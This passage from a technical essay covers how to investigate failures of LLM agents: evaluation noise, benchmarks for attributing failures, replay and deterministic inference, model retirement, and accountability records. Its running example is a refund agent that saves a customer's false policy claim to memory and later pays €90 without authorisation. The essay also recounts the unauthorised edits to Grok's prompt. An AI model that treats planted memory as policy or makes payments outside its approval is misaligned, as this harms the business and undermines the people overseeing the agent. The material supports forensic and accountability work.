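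Noise also makes the search methods less reliable. If a team ablates 40 harmless lines of a prompt and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will on average blame two of them. In a binary search, one wrong test result sends the team to the wrong half of the history. If each of six tests is right 90% of the time, the search succeeds about 53% of the time.

A team can often use fewer runs if it gives both versions the same tasks and checks which results change. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) counts the tasks that an edit fixes (R) and the tasks that it breaks (G). R − G is the net change in the score, and R + G is the churn. Suppose an agent passes 30 fewer of 1,000 tasks with a new prompt, a drop of 3 percentage points. If the prompt broke 30 tasks and fixed none, it almost certainly did harm. If it broke 230 and fixed 200, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large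 about one time in seven.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this noise problem in a large study, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. Users of coding agents often blame the model when the agent gets worse after an update. The researchers kept the model fixed and tested it with 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code, running each release twice on 50 programming tasks. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend.

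With only 100 runs per release, some of that range is noise. The two attempts at a task had the same result 87.7% of the time. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that chance alone would separate the best and worst of 35 identical releases by about 10 points. The actual gap was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others. But a difference of a few points between two neighbouring releases is weak evidence that one is better.

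Token use was a clearer signal. From version 0.1.4 to 0.1.5, the agent's token use per task rose 52%, while its success rate stayed at 26%. Every change in that release had passed the project's automated checks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increase to two of the release's six pull requests, one that rewrote the search tools and one that changed how the model received tool outputs. They identified these by examining the code, which makes the two changes plausible causes. Running the release without each one would be a stronger test.

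### Locating the faulty step in a log

Investigators can also start from the failed run and look for the step where it went wrong. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this, beginning with Who&When, a dataset released in 2025. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step in each log.

Models did poorly at finding the step in an agent's log that caused a failure. *DoVer* (2025) improved the results by numbering the steps and giving the model the guidance that the human labellers had used, but even GPT-5 found the right step only about 20% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) reported that larger models were not consistently better at the task.

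Part of the difficulty is missing information, because the logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues judged that this made at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built a new set of 220 failures, TraceElephant, with the full inputs and metadata that included each agent's prompts and tools. They then removed parts of the record to see how much each one helped:

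| What the investigating model had | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| The full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

This is direct evidence that a record of the configuration helps explain a failure. But even with all the available information, the model still named the wrong step about two thirds of the time, so a company shouldn't treat its answer as established.

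The correct answer is also partly a matter of judgement. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch mistakes and misses one, they blame that component. If the shop had a reviewer that approved the €90, that approval would be the decisive step, even though the false note came first. Before the human labellers discussed uncertain cases, their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

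*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids relying on such judgements by creating the failures itself. The researchers replay a successful run up to a certain step and insert an error there. They keep the run only if the error turns success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset. The experiment therefore shows that the inserted error caused the failure. The method produced 12,326 failures.

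But inserted errors can leave traces that make them easy to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the dataset, where an agent plays text games, the agent's log contained no reasoning after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always guessing the first step or always guessing the last did well on every benchmark it covered. A high score on these tests may therefore show very little about a model's ability to diagnose a failure.

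*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it fixes the failed run. The agents in the study handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. A model reads the log of a failed run and picks one step and a replacement action for it. The researchers restore the run to that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then five more times with the agent's own action as a placebo. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates.

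The placebo matters because agents often recover by themselves. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An engineer who edits a prompt and then reruns the failed task successfully could easily credit the edit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. Its lead over the other models could be due to chance, and 5 of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as other models most often but ranked eighth at repairing failures, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right.

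In one case, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount one step earlier. The agent then failed all five runs, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original action.

A successful repair doesn't show what caused the incident, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. For example, the shop could stop the €90 payment by making the agent ask an employee at the last step, and that would work whether the problem was in the prompt, the memory or the model.

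The faulty step also usually comes later than the change that caused it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether a log can distinguish the origin of a fault from the point where it takes effect, the first visible sign, and the later symptoms. In the refund case, the origin is the note saved on Tuesday at 16:00, which isn't in Wednesday's log. That log does show the fault taking effect when the agent followed the rule, the first visible sign (the missing receipt check), and a later symptom (the payment).

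*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that tries to find the text responsible for a failed run. One model reads the log backwards from the user's correction and names a likely source, such as a prompt, a skill, a tool description or a knowledge base entry. A second model then opens the files to check. On 60 artificial failures, the system located the source 72.7% of the time. When proposing a fix, the second model correctly judged whether to add missing text or update existing text 83% of the time if it could read the files, but only 33% if it could not.

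TRACE relies heavily on the agent's written account of its reasoning, which may be inaccurate. But it can identify a missing instruction as a cause, and if nobody ever wrote the instruction, no version history contains it. The refund agent's prompt never included an instruction to check customers' claims about store policy before saving them. Versions 7 and 8 both lack it, so comparing them would not reveal the gap.

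## Restoring a past configuration and reproducing its behaviour

To fill in its two-by-two table, the refund shop has to run its agent as it was on Wednesday. The shop can easily restore prompt version 8 if the registry still holds it, but making the agent behave as it did that day is harder. How closely a rerun must match the original behaviour depends on what the shop wants to show.

### Three standards of reproduction

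Input restoration means giving the model the same text, tools and settings it had in the original run. Exact reproduction means the rerun also produces the same output, word for word. Statistical reproduction means that, over many reruns, each outcome occurs as often as before, even if the wording differs.

An investigator needs to restore the agent's inputs first, because otherwise the rerun tests a different agent. The investigator then needs payment rates to fill in the two-by-two table, but the wording of the outputs doesn't have to match. A scientist who reports that a new prompt raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 70% needs statistical reproduction, since the claim is about a rate. The scoring method also has to be the same. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the grader's input, rules and decision,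 because some graders are language models whose verdicts vary.

A court that wants to know what the agent did on Wednesday needs the original log and the restored inputs. A rerun is weak evidence on that point, since an agent that pays nine times in ten may refuse when someone tries it again. Reruns are more useful for judging whether the shop should have expected the mistake, because they show how often the agent makes it. A small number of reruns gives only a rough estimate, however. If the agent pays in 18 of 20 reruns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

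None of the three strictly needs exact reproduction, but it is the best check on the record. If a system always gives the same output for the same inputs and the rerun differs, something is missing from the record or has changed since the original run.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A language model does not directly choose its next token. It gives every possible token a score *z*, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature *T* controls how much the draw favours high scores:

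P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the only two candidates are "approve", with a score of 2, and "refuse", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model approves 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it approves 88% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the candidate with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice, the same model given the same prompt at temperature zero often does not produce the same output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported asking Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New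 York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

Rounding can make the same configuration produce different outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the token it chose.

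A user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software picks the fastest way to divide the sums for a batch of that size, which changes the order of the additions. A common explanation was that the order depends on which of a chip's many parallel parts finishes first, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main reason. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result each time.

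The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) rewritten to do this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after some improvements.

### Exact reproduction since 2025

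Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used model-serving program. The slowdown has kept such modes out of most commercial services. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that adding one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%.

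*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes output reproducible with less slowdown than the kernels described above. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to one fixed size while the model generates its answers. In one comparison, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with the earlier kernels. CoRun guarantees the same output only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and the way the model is split across chips all stay the same.

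Deterministic modes do not always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four set-ups with such a mode, two each from SGLang and another serving program, vLLM. It compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying how the server handled each request. Three of the four set-ups matched every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change the chosen token, but users cannot rely on the mode's name alone.

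Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a formal proof supports the result under stated assumptions. Vosti currently runs on a single chip. The researchers point out that a system that always returned zeros would be deterministic, so repeatability is not evidence that an answer is right.

A team that uses a model through a provider's API cannot choose any of these systems, and may not be able to set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026. Earlier API versions reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Google deprecated the same three settings in July. For customers of these models, statistical reproduction is the realistic goal.

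### Pinned versions and retired models

Statistical reproduction still requires the same model. Providers let customers pin a version, which means requesting one fixed release by its full name. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change. The promise does not cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic names an update to this infrastructure as the most likely cause. An investigator who sees a change in the shop's agent cannot check from outside whether such an update caused it.

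A model name also doesn't always show whether it is pinned to one release. Google switched its alias `gemini-flash-latest` to one model in January 2026 and to another in May, so a log that records only the alias also needs a date. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to one fixed release even though the ID has no date, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent dated release.

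Pinning works only until the provider retires the model. The policies differ most in what happens to a request that arrives afterwards:

| Service | Notice before retirement | A later request | Access after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | Fails | Usually none, but Claude Opus 3 stayed available to paid subscribers and, on request, through the API; Anthropic keeps the weights and hopes to reopen past models |
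| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones; possibly 2 weeks for previews | Fails on the standard API | Dedicated capacity, in some cases |
| Google's Gemini API | Varies; two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | Fails for some models; for others, a newer model answers | None described |
| Google Cloud (May 2026) | Published dates; new users lose access a month earlier | Typically fails | None |

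An investigator is better off getting an error than an answer from a different model, because the error is obvious. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google also began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 December. Anyone who reruns an old incident under the old model name without knowing about the redirect will test the wrong model and may conclude that the fault has gone away.

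A company may have little time to rerun an agent on its original model. If the shop's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and paid the €90 on 4 November 2026, the shop had 26 days for its reruns, because Anthropic retired that model on 30 November. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of public access as the reason for retiring models, and acknowledges that retirement limits research. Newer models have more time left. For example, Anthropic will retire Claude Fable 5.2 no sooner than 9 November 2027. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the model file for as long as it likes.

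Providers retire other parts of an agent too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its reusable prompt objects, which let developers store prompts on its service, and told customers to move the text into their own code. Teams that kept their prompt history only there needed to export it before that date. On 17 September, Google replaced its hosted Antigravity agent with a version whose built-in tools had new names and worked differently. For example, the new agent replaces only the lines it needs to change instead of rewriting the whole file. Google scheduled the old version's shutdown for 5 October.

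### What a restored prompt cannot bring back

Even with the right model and prompt, the agent would read different data. The customer's order now shows a €90 refund, so an agent that looks it up today may refuse the request only because the shop has already paid. Websites, stock levels and customers' account details also change.

A fault in a tool may also have disappeared by the time the agent is rerun. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but sometimes gives generic advice because the service rejects lookups above a set limit. An investigator who reruns the conversation at a quieter time will probably get good advice, and would then need a log of the failed lookup to find the fault.

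A rollback does not reverse the €90 payment, and a rerun with working tools could pay the customer again. The shop should replace the payment tool with a dummy that has the same name and description and returns the same kind of confirmation but moves no money.

### Record and replay

Record and replay deals with the changed world by storing the result of every tool call and giving the stored results back to the agent in a later run. The model runs afresh, but each answer from a tool comes from the log:

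```
when the agent calls a tool:
    if the next recorded call has the same name and arguments:
        return the recorded result
    otherwise:
        stop and mark the run as diverged
```

If the agent looks up the order during the rerun, it gets the order as it stood on Wednesday, before the refund. The log should include errors and delays, so a lookup that failed the first time fails again.

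Replay fails when the agent takes a different path. Suppose that on Wednesday it looked up the order and then paid, but on a rerun it first asks for the customer's past refunds. The log contains no result to return for that request. The risk grows with the length of the run because each tool result feeds into the agent's next step, and some runs last for thousands of steps, as Kirgis and colleagues explain. If each step independently has a 98% chance of matching the original, a 4-step run matches throughout 92% of the time and a 50-step run only 36% of the time.

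The shop could let the agent call the real tool at that point, but this would mix today's data with Wednesday's. It could use a second model to generate a plausible result, but the outcome would then depend partly on made-up data. Restoring a copy of the shop's database from Wednesday is the most reliable choice, though it does not cover outside websites or other companies' systems.

Discarding the reruns that diverge from the recorded path would bias the result. If 60 of 100 reruns follow that path and pay while the other 40 diverge, the payment rate is between 60% and 100%, depending on how many of the 40 also pay. Counting only the 60 would give 100%, because the recorded path ended in a payment.

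This causes the most trouble when investigators test a changed configuration, which is the comparison they care about. When the shop removes the gold-customer note, the agent will probably ask for a receipt. It didn't do that on Wednesday, so the log contains neither the request nor a reply. Replay is good for checking that a restored configuration still behaves as before, but testing a changed one usually requires a working copy of the tools.

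Some investigators restart a run partway through, as Canale and Soulis did to test repairs. When they do, the model processes its earlier output as part of the prompt instead of generating it again, and this alone can change the arithmetic. Qin and colleagues compared these two ways of processing the same text in one of SGLang's deterministic set-ups and found that the scores matched in only 3 of 384 cases.

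Restarting also needs a saved state. *GITHARNESS* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves a checkpoint after each successful turn, holding both the user's current requirements and the agent's work so far. When the user changes their mind, the system restores a suitable checkpoint and continues on a new branch. Unlike ChronoMem, it keeps the later versions. In one set of search tasks where users revised their requests over seven turns, the agent scored 56% with these checkpoints, 41% when it started again each time and 34% when it simply carried on.

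The design suits collaboration better than investigation, because the system saves nothing from a turn that fails. An investigator would want the state just before and just after the failure. A checkpoint of the agent's work also does not include the outside systems the agent has changed.

### What to store for one refund

The specification below is for the €90 decision and assumes that the shop rents its model. The last column shows which standards of reproduction require each item.

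| Item | What to store | Who can supply it | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the model | For every call: version 8 with its gaps filled, the conversation, and the memory entries about gold customers | Shop | All three |
| Tool descriptions | The exact wording sent with each call | Shop | All three |
| Request settings | Full model ID, API version, output limit and any effort setting | Shop | All three |
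| Tool results | Every call and result in order, with errors and times | Shop | All three |
| Harness | Code version, step limit and rules for retrying | Shop, or the provider if it hosts the agent | Statistical and exact |
| Outside state | The order and customer records just before the payment, and the date and time | Shop; the payment company for its own records | Statistical and exact, if the agent diverges |
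| Original output | The reply, the refund call and any reasoning returned | Shop; **provider only** for reasoning it withholds | Comparison with any rerun |
| Text the provider inserts | Any instructions added after the request arrives | **Provider only** | All three |
| Model weights | The release behind the model ID | **Provider only** | Statistical and exact |
| Serving logic | The router, safety classifiers and sampling logic in force on Wednesday | **Provider only** | Statistical and exact |
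| Random state | The seed or other starting point for sampling | **Provider only**, unless the API lets the shop set it | Exact |
| Numerical conditions | Chips, number format, server software and batch sizes | **Provider only** | Exact |

The shop has to save the text for every call because the instructions and tools can change during a conversation. Releasebot lists a preview feature, dated 3 December 2026, that lets developers send Gemini 4 models new system instructions and add or remove tools mid-conversation.

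Once its own rows are complete, the shop can show what it sent and what came back. It can also estimate how often the agent makes the same payment, as long as the provider still offers the model and hasn't changed the serving logic much. The shop should try one rerun with the dummy payment tool as soon as it has saved the package, because it can probably still find a missing tool result or memory entry that week.

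## Who made a change and who answers for it

The shop can now show what its agent received on Wednesday and roughly how often the agent would make the same payment. It still has to decide who should answer for the €90.

### Four roles in one refund

The question "who did it?" covers four roles. The author writes the new text. Someone else may put it into force, for example by moving a label. The approver uses their authority to permit the change. An organisation answers for the result, which means it owes other people an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against confusing responsibility with liability, the narrower matter of who must pay compensation. For example, a shop can owe its customers an explanation even when it doesn't owe them money.

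Suppose a colleague drafted prompt version 8 a week before the employee moved the "production" label to it. The roles for the two changes would be:

| Role | Prompt version 8 | Note about gold customers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it | The colleague | The agent, repeating a customer's claim |
| Put it into force | The employee who moved the label | The agent, by saving it where later sessions would read it |
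| Approved it | Nobody on record | Nobody |
| Answers for it | The shop | The shop |

The colleague, the employee, the customer and the agent all affected the outcome. The customer may have been mistaken or lying, but had no authority over the shop's rules. The agent cannot be disciplined or pay damages.

The shop also cannot expect the model's provider to take responsibility. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the product documentation of four coding agents with the terms of seven providers. The terms generally leave customers responsible for what they do with a model's output. Anthropic, for example, tells customers in its commercial terms to evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose. The law may add duties that are not in the contract.

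### The argument from records to accountability

Many researchers use a model of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, including Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, in *Accountability Capture* (2025). In this model, an actor owes an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a regulator or a court, which can question the account and respond. The case for keeping change records then rests on three premises:

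1. The record identifies an actor.
2. Someone can make that actor explain the change.
3. Someone has the power to judge the explanation and impose consequences.

A company that keeps good records can be held to account if all three conditions hold, but it might escape accountability if any one of them fails.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited them for machine learning in 2022. The first, "many hands", is the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome, which threatens the first premise. Developers can also treat bugs as unavoidable, or blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. These two barriers affect the second premise because they offer excuses instead of explanations. The fourth, "ownership without liability", undermines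 the third premise because a company can own software without facing consequences for the harm it does.

### Whether the record identifies the right person

A change record helps when several people contributed to an outcome. Without one, the colleague and the employee could each say that the other had raised the limit. But the earlier tests showed that the payment happened only when both version 8 and the note were present, so a list of names doesn't show how to divide the responsibility. The list may also omit the most important person, because it covers only this week's changes and somebody decided months ago to let the agent write to its memory without review.

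Many platforms don't record an approver. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) examined the documentation of 47 platforms. Of the 20 that test and release ordinary software, 13 recorded by default who approved a deployment and when. Only 8 of the 27 platforms for models and agents did so, and 14 described no such record. Two independent readings of the documentation agreed on only 16 of those 27 platforms, so the exact counts are uncertain.

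Some records also name someone other than the person who made or approved the change. Azarang found platforms that record who requested a deployment but not who approved it. Another system keeps only the name of the last person to edit an entry. If the shop used that system and someone corrected a typo on Thursday, their name would replace the name of the employee who made Tuesday's change.

A record that names the right approver may still not show that the approval was valid. Azarang proposes a test called authority continuity, which requires that an entitled person approved what was deployed, within the right scope and in the right order relative to the evidence. Suppose a manager approved a draft with an €80 limit on Monday and the colleague then changed it to €100. The record would correctly name the manager, but the approval would not cover version 8. If the test results arrived only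 on Wednesday, the manager also could not have relied on them. Azarang found no platform that checks this order automatically, although the timestamps are often available.

### Shared keys, pipelines and agent sessions

The recorded actor is often not a person. It may be a shared API key or, when an agent edits one of Anthropic's memory stores, a session. An automated pipeline, a program that tests and releases changes, may record itself as the actor for every change, so an investigator has to find out who started it.

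Coding agents show how little agreement there is about whom to name. Farrag and Saber found these practices in the vendors' documentation:

| Coding agent | How its work appears in the record |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent is the author of a commit and the person who assigned the task is co-author; a link leads to the session log |
| Devin | The agent's commits appear under a bot's name, but comments that a user writes through Devin appear under the user's name |
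| Claude Code | Replies in code reviews appear under the user's account, with a label in the text; commits name the model as co-author unless someone turns this off |
| Cursor | A badge confirms that a commit came from Cursor, but the documentation does not say whether the agent or the person is listed as author |

A search for everything a user had written would therefore return some of Claude Code's replies. With Copilot, the same search might return the agent's commits because the user is their co-author. An investigator who assumes that both products use the same convention could blame the wrong party.

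Sharing an automation can also remove a person's name from it. A Cursor automation runs under its creator's account until the team takes ownership, and then under a shared service account. This keeps the automation from failing when its creator leaves the company, but the team would need a separate record of who is in charge of it.

One technical remedy is to give each agent run its own identity. Cursor's cloud agents can obtain a signed token that expires after five minutes and that other services can verify. With a similar token, a payment company could confirm which run had requested the €90. But Cursor's token identifies the run as a whole, and any process on the agent's virtual machine can obtain one if it can reach the token service. The token also doesn't show who authorized the agent.

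That requires a delegation record. US government security guidance, which Azarang quotes, already asks for systems that can trace an action to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". The PROV standard has a relation for this. For the gold-customer note, the shop could write:

```
wasAssociatedWith(save_note, agent_session, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(agent_session, refund_agent_owner, save_note)
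actedOnBehalfOf(refund_agent_owner, shop, save_note)
```

Here, the owner is a named employee in charge of the refund agent. The customer does not appear in these lines, although the customer started Tuesday's session by writing to the shop. A log that recorded only who started each session would name the customer, who never had authority to set refund rules. A useful delegation record therefore has to distinguish the person who triggered a run from the person whose authority the agent used.

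Farrag and Saber describe two related proposals from 2026. Nian and colleagues propose measuring whether an investigator can reconstruct the chain of delegation from an agent's log. Rhodes and Kang propose a "proof of execution", which lets an outsider check that an agent stayed within a contract set in advance. If the shop's contract only capped refunds at €100, the payment would pass. The proof would not show that the contract should also have required a receipt, so someone would still have to answer for the contract's terms.

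### Whether the approver can explain the change

The second premise assumes that the person named in the record understood what they approved. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that this becomes impossible when agents produce changes faster than people can check them. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision *D* as a case in which

D occurred, and no entity E had both authority over D and capacity for D

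Authority is the formal right to make a decision, while capacity is having enough time, attention and information to understand the decision and how it could go wrong. Suppose agents submit 60 changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes. One reviewer can check 24 in an eight-hour day. If company policy requires that person to approve all 60 that day, at least some will be approved without careful review, and the record won't show which ones.

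Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that more automated tests can make this worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the green tick instead of the change. This is plausible, but they offer no data. Good tests could reject enough bad changes to leave the reviewer more time for the rest, and the company could hold changes in a queue until somebody can read them. Their argument is strongest where managers reward speed and nobody is allowed to delay a release.

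Farrag and Saber found the same problem in actual products. The documented fields for a submitted review in GitHub's audit log do not show whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or what the reviewer checked. Cursor sells a feature in which an AI agent assesses the risk of a change and approves it if the risk is below a limit the customer has set. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions, but the agent may approve changes after a person has set the limit just once.

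These findings come from documentation, so they don't show how often teams approve changes without reading them. Claims that a vendor documents nothing are also easy to get wrong. Other readers refuted five of Farrag and Saber's eight original claims of this kind.

GitHub does not let a person who asks Copilot's cloud agent for a change approve the resulting pull request. This stops someone from using the agent to get around a requirement for a second person's approval, although the second person may still approve the change without reading it.

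Kroll (2021) argues in *Outlining Traceability* that traceability requires evidence of how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. The records should connect the system's mechanical operation to the human decisions behind it. By this standard, "approved at 13:40" is a poor record because it omits what the approver thought the change was for. Kroll also found gaps between these requirements and the available tools.

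### An audit trail that includes decisions

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that puts human decisions in the same log as technical changes. It has three kinds of decision entry. An approval permits something, such as a release. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that someone stands behind, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each entry names the person who owns the decision and records the reason, its scope, any conditions, and links to supporting documents.

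Shortened and adapted to the refund shop, two entries might read:

```
13:40  Approval
       owner: customer service manager
       scope: refund-agent, version 8
       reason: too many small refunds wait for staff
       condition: customer must provide a receipt

14:00  ServingConfigChanged
       actor: shop employee
       change: production label, version 7 to version 8
```

The receipt condition would matter on Wednesday because the manager had approved refunds of up to €100 only with a receipt, so nobody had authorised the €90 payment. The employee could also show that the manager had approved the higher limit. The shop would then want to know why the agent could change the receipt rule through its memory.

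A company can make the trail stricter by requiring approval before deployment, with waivers for emergencies. If the manager is away and an employee has to act at once, a waiver can record who allowed the exception and when it expires. Without a waiver, an investigator who finds no approval cannot tell an emergency from carelessness.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that this is practical. A few lines of code connect it to common tools for training and serving models. A compliance officer can add an approval, waiver or attestation by entering its details in a separate command-line tool, without touching the application. Each entry contains a hash that links it to the previous entry, and a checking function reports the first mismatch.

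The library shows that one log can hold both kinds of entry. The paper reports no trial in a working company, and it does not test whether people would fill in the reasons honestly, whether investigators would reach better conclusions, or whether the log would change anyone's behaviour. The user types the owner's name into the command-line tool, so unless the company added a login or personal signature, an employee could enter the manager's name and the hashes would preserve a false approval. None of the ready-made connections covers an agent's memory, so the shop would have to write its own to record the note about gold customers.

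### Who judged the changes to Grok

In 2025, xAI had two scandals over unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt, and the company investigated itself both times.

In February, when users found the instruction shielding Elon Musk and Donald Trump, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed the change to a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to Fortune. Fortune also quotes him as saying that "the system is working as it should". According to eWeek, he added that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that code reviewers had missed it.

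xAI disclosed something about who wrote the instruction and why, and admitted that its review had failed. It said much less about that failure, and the employee's previous job doesn't explain why reviewers let the instruction through.

Someone made the second change, the prompt edit behind Grok's unsolicited claims about "white genocide", at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, 14 May. In a statement on Thursday night, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that the edit violated company policy and circumvented its review process. In February, by contrast, reviewers had a chance to catch the change but missed it.

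The exact time suggests that xAI had a record of the edit, but VentureBeat noted that the company did not name anyone, publish the wording or explain how the edit avoided review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not disclose what happened to the staff involved. Gizmodo pointed out that the statement strongly suggested an insider but did not plainly say that an employee was responsible. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" had done it, but a chatbot's answer is poor evidence about who edited its prompt.

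On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that this might be a side effect of the same edit, because the temporary prompt, as Grok recited it, included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. Outsiders could have tested this if xAI had published the wording of the edit.

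xAI made three promises in its statement. The events of July 2025, when retired instructions led Grok to praise Hitler, give some evidence about each:

| Promise | Later evidence | Was it kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public can review every change | xAI opened a public repository and published several later fixes there, but, as Willison found, the lines it blamed in July were not in it | Partly |
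| Add checks so that employees cannot change the prompt without review | The statement did not describe the checks; July's faulty update reached users, but xAI's account doesn't establish whether anyone reviewed it | Unknown |
| Set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours | In July, the retired instructions stayed active for about 16 hours | Unknown, but any such team did not stop the problem overnight |

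Even a complete set of published prompts would not show changes made outside the prompts. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder reported that when someone asked for more openness about Grok's other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

Public prompts gave outsiders some power, as February's reversal showed, but outsiders could not question the reviewers, inspect the company's logs or impose a penalty. In May, xAI held the records, judged the explanation and chose how much to disclose. Its records may have been good enough to support discipline, but the public could not find out whether xAI had disciplined anyone.

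### Blame for the nearest employee

Detailed logs can also make accountability less fair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. A piece on AIhub adds that such people also do much of the corrective work that prevents failures, while the AI gets the credit. The change records name the shop's employee as the person who moved the label on Tuesday, but the employee may also fix ten bad refunds a week that the records don't show.

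Employees have reason to worry about this, and some resist. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems, and 23 reported that staff had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. But 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. The survey covered many kinds of software and did not measure who got the blame after a failure, so it is only indirect evidence for the objection.

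Ojewale and colleagues also warn that logs should not become an excuse to monitor workers. They recommend limiting the personal information in a log, restricting who can read it and recording each time someone does.

Keeping fewer records would not necessarily protect junior staff. In February 2025, xAI publicly blamed an individual employee without publishing any log. A record of the manager's approval would protect the shop's employee from such an accusation. A log that covers only the last person to touch the system is dangerous, so the shop should also record who allowed the agent to write to memory without review, who decided how many changes each reviewer must approve, and who waived a test to meet a deadline.

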